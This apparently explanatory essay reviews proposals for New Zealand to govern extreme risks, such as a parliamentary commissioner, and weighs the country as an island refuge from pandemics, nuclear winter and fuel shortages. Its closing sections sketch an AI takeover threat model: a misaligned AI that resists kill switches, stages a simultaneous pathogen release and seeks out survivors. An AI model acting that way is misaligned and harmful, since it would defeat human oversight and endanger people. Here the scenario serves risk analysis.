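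They want the new body to rank risks by the yearly harm that action could be expected to prevent. This is a better measure than the expected deaths in their 2022 slides, which don't account for whether New Zealand could do anything about a risk.

### Why they want a parliamentary commissioner

The table sets out the main options that Boyd and Wilson compare.

| Option | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
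| Risk team in the prime minister's department | Already exists; close to the top decision-makers; works across ministries | Secretive; politicians could use it for their own ends |
| Commission, like the Climate Change Commission | Independent advice; clear responsibility | Outside the core of government, which can ignore it |
| Auditor-General | Already exists; wide powers; reports to Parliament | Extreme risk would be one task among many; the office's focus is auditing |
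| Ministry for the Future | Many experts in one place | A minister controls it; little reach into other departments |
| Parliamentary select committee | A lasting part of Parliament; can run inquiries | Political; Parliament has made too little use of experts |
| Parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks | Independent; wide powers; law can require regular public reports | Outside the core of government, which can ignore it |

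They favour the commissioner, who would work with a select committee of members of Parliament. Their model is the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, who is an officer of Parliament, like the ombudsman and the auditor-general. McGee explains in *Ombudsmen and officers of Parliament* that the governor-general appoints these officers on Parliament's recommendation and that they work independently of the government.

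The office's main attraction is that Parliament could design it from scratch. It would have no established ways of working, it would work only on extreme risks, and its head would be someone who understands them. Boyd and Wilson want a law that guarantees its funding and sets when it must report. The commissioner could also help the heads of government departments with the briefings on long-term risks that they have had to publish every three years since 2022. Boyd and Wilson doubt that departments can do this well alone, because New Zealand has few think tanks or large companies studying the long term.

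In 2020 they would have put their specialist unit in the prime minister's department or a ministry, but by 2021 they thought both were too exposed to politics. They had seen official work on risk fade when governments changed. For example, a series of reports called "Understanding Risk" ended after Peter Gluckman finished his term as the prime minister's chief science adviser and a new government took over.

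They also have a good reason for wanting an office that deals only with extreme risks, which is that an office for the future in general can easily spend its time on familiar problems. Wales has a future generations commissioner with legal powers to represent people not yet born. Boyd and Wilson looked through the commissioner's website and found just three documents containing the word "catastrophic" and none containing "existential". The commissioner's 2020 report concentrated on matters such as jobs, transport and climate.

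Boyd and Wilson admit that a government could ignore their commissioner, as it sometimes seems to ignore the commissioner for the environment. They say the same of a commission, which they also criticise as "not sufficiently central". But the commissioner would be no more central. The office would sit at the heart of Parliament, as they say, but departments take their instructions from ministers.

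Their comparison is also a little unfair, because they judge most of the other options by how such bodies work now, but the commissioner by what an ideal design could achieve. They partly concede this by saying other structures could work if designed to meet the seven requirements. A law doesn't guarantee the commissioner's survival, since a later Parliament could repeal it.

A commissioner would still be worth having. The office could publish a proper risk register, and the select committee could ask ministers in public what they had done about it. That would deal with secrecy and the lack of anyone responsible. But New Zealand would still need a strong team close to the prime minister to move money and make departments work together. Boyd and Wilson allow that the ideal might be a package of measures, with the commissioner as a first step.

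The office would probably do less about AI than about other dangers. Boyd and Wilson anticipate the objection that New Zealand has little influence on global risks. They reply that the country should concentrate on risks that might begin there, on resilience, and on catastrophes it is unusually likely to survive. Their examples are biological threats and nuclear or volcanic winters. On AI, the commissioner would be limited mostly to research and diplomacy, like the specialist unit of 2020.

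Others have proposed different bodies. In 2021 Gluckman and Anne Bardsley, of the Auckland research centre Koi Tū, wanted the Auditor-General to oversee risk assessment. Boyd and Wilson thought Gluckman and Bardsley's report neglected the worst dangers, including misaligned AI. After the storms of early 2023, Gluckman and Bardsley called for a national risk assessment authority, according to Koi Tū's *National risk assessment authority needed to better prepare for risk*. Both pairs want outsiders to be able to examine the government's assessments, so they disagree mainly about which risks to include and where to put the office.

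### What parties and voters have said

*Where do the parties stand?* (Wilson, Broadbent and colleagues, 2023) gives the parties' full answers to the 2023 pre-election survey. The question about a law like the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act listed climate change, nuclear war and "out-of-control artificial intelligence" as risks the law could cover. Only Te Pāti Māori, which represents Māori interests, was willing to consider such a law. National and the Greens had no plans for one, and Labour and ACT did not answer directly.

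No party expressed concern about AI, even when prompted. ACT wrote that it "currently has no views" on nuclear war or out-of-control AI, which Wilson and colleagues found "refreshingly transparent". When asked about resilience to long-term global risks, National said the most important thing was to grow the economy.

These short answers show that the parties had not thought much about the subject. The parties might still support a commissioner, since the survey asked about an American law rather than Boyd and Wilson's proposal. The survey also left out New Zealand First, which was outside Parliament at the time but joined National and ACT in government after the election. Wilson and colleagues note that the country's Productivity Commission had recommended a parliamentary commissioner for future generations. The new government abolished the Productivity Commission in 2024, which supports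 Boyd and Wilson's point that advisory bodies disappear easily.

The public seems more willing. In Kerr and colleagues' July 2024 survey of 1,012 adults, 66% wanted specific government plans and 60% supported a dedicated commission or agency, with margins of error of three or four percentage points. Between 8% and 15% were opposed, and about a quarter were neutral or unsure. Support did not differ significantly by political orientation, gender or ethnicity, but it rose with age, education, income and, most consistently, trust in scientists.

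The two questions used different examples. As the University of Otago describes them, the question about plans mentioned a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere and the release of an engineered disease. The question about an agency to monitor and report on extreme risks mentioned bioweapons, nuclear war and "rogue artificial intelligence". So 60% backed an agency that would monitor AI among other risks. We can't tell how many would want it for AI alone, or whether including AI contributed to the lower figure.

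Neither survey question included a cost. People can easily agree that the government should have a plan for nuclear war when the alternative is presumably having none. They might answer differently if the money came from hospitals, or if they had to choose between a new agency and a larger team in an existing department. The survey shows that few people object to the idea and that a party could adopt it without offending its own voters, but it doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over it.

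### The 2026 election

New Zealand still had no such agency in September 2025, when Kerr and colleagues again called for one, this time suggesting it might be a joint body with Australia. A year later, AI had become an election issue. In *What could NZ do better as the clouds of AI apocalypse circle*, Manhire (2026) wrote about the "troubling odds" that serious people give of machines wiping out humanity.

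The parties argued mostly about other things. Six had published AI commitments by the time advance voting opened, according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). They agreed that new data centres should supply their own electricity, but disagreed about whether the country needed a dedicated AI office or regulator. The Greens promised to regulate AI, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'We don't work for AI'*.

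Labour's proposal comes closest to what Boyd and Wilson want. In *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), the New Zealand Labour Party promises a new Office of AI to coordinate the work of different departments, and a senior minister who would answer for it. Oliver (2026), in *Labour's AI plan*, reports that the plan also includes stronger copyright protection for creators and new rules for data centres. In its statement, Labour promises protection from harmful uses of AI but doesn't mention catastrophe or systems that escape human control.

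An Office of AI would meet two of the seven requirements, coordination and accountability, but only for AI. It could not compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war, and a minister would be in charge of it. It would have the access to government that a parliamentary commissioner lacks, but a new government could close it more easily. Whether it is created depends on the government formed after the election on 7 November 2026.

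## How an island nation might survive, and whether that helps against AI

A commissioner in Wellington could do little to stop a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that began overseas, so Boyd and Wilson have also studied how New Zealand might survive one. They hope to make the country an *island refuge*, an island nation that could keep a population alive and a society working through a global catastrophe. Even if almost everyone else died, a society that kept its food supply and technical knowledge could eventually repopulate the world and rebuild industry.

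For the world as a whole, most of a refuge's value therefore lies in future generations and depends on how much weight we give them. New Zealand's government has a simpler reason to prepare, because the survivors would be its own citizens.

### Twenty islands and a pandemic

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 sovereign island states with no land borders and more than 250,000 people. They left out smaller places because a larger population has a better chance of restarting industrial civilisation. They scored each country on nine domains covering its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first because it produces far more food and energy than it needs. According to the University of Otago, New Zealand was close behind, followed by Iceland.

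These scores mostly measure what a country has, but a refuge also depends on what its government does. Boyd and Wilson admit that they barely explored how quickly each country could close its borders. They also leave open how to weight each domain, whether a smaller area such as Tasmania or New Zealand's South Island would make a better refuge, and what residents think of the idea. The speed of border closure is the most serious gap, because a food surplus doesn't protect a country if the infection arrives first. Boyd notes that the International Health Regulations, the global rules on outbreaks, don't generally support closing borders, but argues that their drafters did not have threats to human survival in mind.

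Covid-19 soon provided a test. In *Pandemic Refuges*, Baum and Adams (2022) looked up the death rates of the ten islands that Boyd and Wilson had rated highest in a 2021 update. By January 2022, Covid-19 had killed an estimated 1.5 people per 100,000 in New Zealand, 11 in Australia and 18 in Iceland, compared with 299 in the United States. The other seven islands ranged from 56 in Japan to 340 in Trinidad and Tobago. The 2021 update already used data from the first nine months of the pandemic, so this is a weaker test than it seems. But the same three countries had led the original ranking, which Boyd and Wilson made before the pandemic.

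Boyd, Baker and colleagues, including Wilson, compared 193 countries and territories, 48 of them islands, in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025). They measured age-adjusted excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. Islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. The five places that openly tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than expected. Longer border closures were associated with lower mortality on islands but not elsewhere, although the link weakened once they adjusted for government corruption. They found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth.

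One of those five places was China, which has land borders with 14 countries. Baum and Adams use China and Western Australia to argue that a refuge doesn't have to be an island. They add that civilisation would almost certainly survive a catastrophe that spared China, because China is so large and has so much industry. Its survival would be less certain if the place spared were New Zealand.

Covid-19 was also a mild test. Quarantine failed several times in both Australia and New Zealand, and each country had time to bring the outbreaks under control. A virus that spread as easily and killed most of the people it infected might not allow for even one such failure.

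### Enough food, not enough diesel

A nuclear war would threaten New Zealand differently, through nuclear winter. In a 2022 study, Boyd and Wilson reduced each island's normal food production by the crop losses other researchers had modelled. They ruled out every island with less than 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. In the worst case, with 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere, only five of 38 island nations met that threshold.

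| Country | Normal production (kcal per person per day) | Severe nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 |
| Indonesia (failed) | 4,670 | 1,854 |

These figures come from the preprint, and the published version revised some of them without changing the main conclusions. By the preprint's figures, Australia could feed another 85 million people and New Zealand another four million. Wilson later told a reporter that New Zealanders would have enough to eat even if crops fell by 61% (The Irish Times, *Australia and New Zealand 'best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse'*, 2023).

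Much of New Zealand's food surplus is milk. The dairy products it now exports would alone supply 142% of the population's food energy needs in a severe nuclear winter, but only if farmers could still collect the milk and factories could still process it. Crops that people can eat directly would provide much less. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* concludes that New Zealand doesn't currently grow enough frost-resistant food crops to feed everyone after a nuclear war.

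Boyd and Wilson also compared the islands on 13 factors, including energy, infrastructure, political stability and military spending. Australia again came first and New Zealand second. But this kind of average ranking can hide a fatal weakness. New Zealand gets credit for producing 76% of its own energy, yet it has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its diesel, and trucks carry almost all its food. It also depends on foreign spare parts, and often on foreign experts to fit them.

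Boyd and Wilson therefore disagree with Toby Ord, who found it hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't survive with most of its technology and institutions intact. They think a country cut off from trade could revert to something like eighteenth-century farming as its fuel ran out and its machines broke down. They concede that earlier research on refuges, including their own, "may not have sufficiently emphasised the importance of trade". This is a large concession, because a society that had lost its industry would struggle to rebuild industry elsewhere.

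### The catastrophe resilience project

That worry led to the Aotearoa New Zealand Catastrophe Resilience Project, or NZCat (Aotearoa is the Māori name for New Zealand). Boyd and Wilson ran it with Ben Payne, a disaster researcher, and Sam Ragnarsson, a data specialist. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, helped pay for it. The team interviewed experts from a range of fields about what would fail after a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, and discussed the work with a panel at a public webinar in October 2023. They were updating a 1987 study, which had found that New Zealand society could break down even if no bombs fell on the country.

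NZCat similarly concluded that the main danger to New Zealand is a long breakdown of trade, which would cut off industrial supplies, including fuel for farm machinery, while a colder climate reduced the harvest. Expert interviews are a reasonable way to find weak points that don't appear in statistics, but they can't show how a society would behave if several things failed at once.

New Zealand uses more than 3.7 billion litres of diesel a year and has only 21 days' supply onshore, according to Adapt Research. If farms, food trucks and other essential users could manage on a twentieth of normal consumption, and the government reserved all the diesel for them from the first day, the stock would last 420 days.

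After that, the country would have to make its own fuel, for instance from canola. If a hectare of canola gave 1,000 litres of biodiesel a year, essential users would need 185,000 hectares. Replacing all the diesel would take 3.7 million hectares, about a seventh of New Zealand's land. The yield and the essential users' one-twentieth share of diesel are round figures for illustration, not NZCat's estimates, and a nuclear winter would lower the yield. On these figures, biofuel could keep tractors running but not the whole economy. Even that would depend on which users count as essential, and on having the crops and processing plants ready before the diesel runs out.

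NZCat therefore recommends a new National Fuel Plan to work out how much fuel each critical sector needs and how to supply it. It ranks this second in urgency, after a national risk assessment that includes global catastrophes. Boyd and Wilson also want backup communications and shipping between the islands, and a law that defines basic needs and requires the government to provide for them.

Growing food close to the people who eat it would also save fuel. Boyd's team modelled Palmerston North, a city of 91,000 people, and found that growing food within a one-kilometre radius could meet 80% of the city's needs, according to Scoop's *Researchers ask how we could survive a nuclear war in Palmerston North*. Boyd and Wilson now want to protect such land from developers, as Otago Daily Times' *Growing for our own needs* reports. This is one of the cheaper ways to prepare, though it would leave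 less land for building in a country that wants more houses.

### Stress, trigger, crisis

In August 2025, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) released *Building New Zealand's long-term resilience to hazards*, the draft that Wilson and his co-authors faulted for neglecting AI. It cites Covid-19 and recent storms as evidence that "global trends and events have domestic consequences". In *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) welcome the draft's emphasis on acting before disaster strikes. They object that it deals mainly with familiar natural hazards and leaves out war, even though a distant war could cut off the trade New Zealand depends on.

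They recommend a model, developed by other researchers, that separates slow *stresses* from sudden *triggers*. If the world came to rely on a handful of food exporters and shipping routes, that would be a stress, and it might cause no trouble for years. If a volcano in Indonesia then covered the ports of South-East Asia with ash, the eruption would be the trigger. It would become a global *crisis* because the system had no spare capacity.

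Boyd and Wilson list 14 stresses, from climate change to economic inequality, each able to make the others worse. With so many, almost any disaster will fit the model afterwards, and a government can't use it to decide which stress to deal with first. They describe the list as illustrative and ask for more research. The model is more useful for showing what different disasters have in common. Nearly all of them would interrupt trade, so fuel stocks and local substitutes would help whatever the cause.

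AI is one of the 14. Boyd and Wilson fear abrupt failures in electricity, communications, transport and finance, a loss of human decision-making capacity, and irreversible changes such as totalitarian surveillance. They propose safety research, rules for AI, and human oversight of critical systems with "kill switches". They also want modular systems, built in separable parts so that the parts don't all fail at once.

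A kill switch is useful only if the power station can run without the software. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review that Boyd co-wrote, gives the example of Ukraine, which returned its electricity grid to manual control after Russian cyberattacks disrupted the digital equipment. Newer grids are less likely to have that option. New Zealand also can't switch off a system in a foreign data centre, and a capable misaligned AI might stop its operators from using the switch. Boyd and Wilson's proposals are sensible protection against faulty software but weak against an AI that resists control.

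The government's final briefing of February 2026 answered some of the criticism. It describes the worldwide effects of very large eruptions and includes access to food, shelter, water and electricity in its definition of resilience. An annex makes the national risk register public. The register lists 14 hazards and 11 security threats, including armed conflict and disruption from AI, but gives no probabilities or scenarios. Boyd and Wilson found only one phrase about liquid fuel.

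That same year, a conflict in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, and New Zealand had a fuel crisis even though there had been no nuclear war. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd says that his group had published work on this weakness in 2023 and that the foreign ministry had modelled this exact scenario in July 2025. The crisis is good evidence that NZCat had picked the right weak point, but weaker evidence on whether New Zealand could survive losing nearly all trade for years. The business ministry had sought a study of fuel security up to 2035, but in April 2026 Boyd and Wilson were still asking for both of NZCat's most urgent measures. Their group also wants a register of possible protective measures and their costs, so that the Treasury could compare them with other ways of saving lives.

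### Refugees, attack and false security

A country with surplus food would attract people who have none. Boyd and Wilson warn that refugees or invaders could reach Australia through South-East Asia, and that Australia would need to plan for them. After a nuclear war, the surplus could feed many newcomers, but in a pandemic any of them might be infected, and the refuge might have to turn away people who would then die. Baum and Adams distinguish closed refuges from open ones, which allow some contact with the outside and can help other survivors. They suggest that the best pandemic refuge may be a fairly open one, but that depends on quarantine working.

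A refuge could also be a target. Australia is a military ally of the United States and hosts the Pine Gap intelligence station. Boyd thinks an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that destroys electronics) could damage New Zealand even if it were aimed at Australia. He proposes preparing at least two islands in different hemispheres. Iceland is the obvious northern candidate, but it belongs to NATO and its harvests would suffer far more from the cold.

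Preparing to survive a nuclear war might also make people less determined to prevent one. Boyd and Wilson reply that efforts to prevent nuclear war "should be greatly intensified" and that somebody must still plan in case they fail. The objection is weak for New Zealand, whose fuel reserves are unlikely to make the United States or Russia more willing to fight. Complacency among New Zealanders is a more realistic danger. Wilson told The Irish Times that he worried about "a false security for New Zealand", and headlines that call the country one of the safest places on Earth add to that risk.

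Jehn and colleagues conclude that nowhere is resilient to every kind of global catastrophe, because isolation can keep out fuel and medicine as well as viruses. Australia does best in their review and New Zealand also appears often, but much of the research comes from a small group that focuses on those two countries. Others, such as Uruguay, might do as well if researchers studied them.

### Does distance help against AI?

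In 2021 Boyd and Wilson did not name AI among the catastrophes that New Zealand is unusually likely to survive, although AI came first in their ranking of risks a year later. The review by Jehn and colleagues covers seven hazards, including cyberattacks, but not AI.

Distance protects an island from a virus because the virus has to travel, and from a nuclear winter because the Southern Hemisphere cools less. Both dangers eventually pass. AI could cause a catastrophe of this kind, and a refuge would still help. New Zealand could close its border if a terrorist used AI to design a virus and released it in Europe, and it would need the same food and diesel in a nuclear war whether or not AI contributed to it.

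An attack on infrastructure is harder to escape. Malicious software reaches Wellington as fast as London. In 2022 New Zealand had only four undersea fibre connections to the internet and relied on two foreign companies to host much of its data. Once systems had failed, distance would make repairs harder, because replacement parts and engineers would have to come from overseas. Local food and renewable electricity would still be a great advantage if people could run the grid by hand.

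Unlike a virus, a misaligned AI that set out to remove human opposition could go looking for survivors. It could arrange for somebody to release a pathogen in Auckland on the same day as everywhere else, which would make a closed border useless. Disconnecting the country from the internet might gain some time, unless the AI already had computers or people working for it in New Zealand. The danger also might not pass. The islanders could reopen the border once a pandemic had died out, but after an AI takeover, the system that had defeated everyone else would still be there. They would survive only as long as it couldn't reach them or didn't try to.

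How much a refuge would help against AI therefore depends on how many AI catastrophes would be accidents or human attacks with limited reach, and how many would be caused by a system that kept going until it had control. Nobody has a reliable estimate. Boyd's view that many routes to extinction pass through a pandemic or a war is encouraging only if the AI stops after the pandemic or war. New Zealand has good reason to store diesel and protect its farmland because of wars, eruptions and ordinary pandemics, but it would be a mistake to count this as a policy on misaligned AI.
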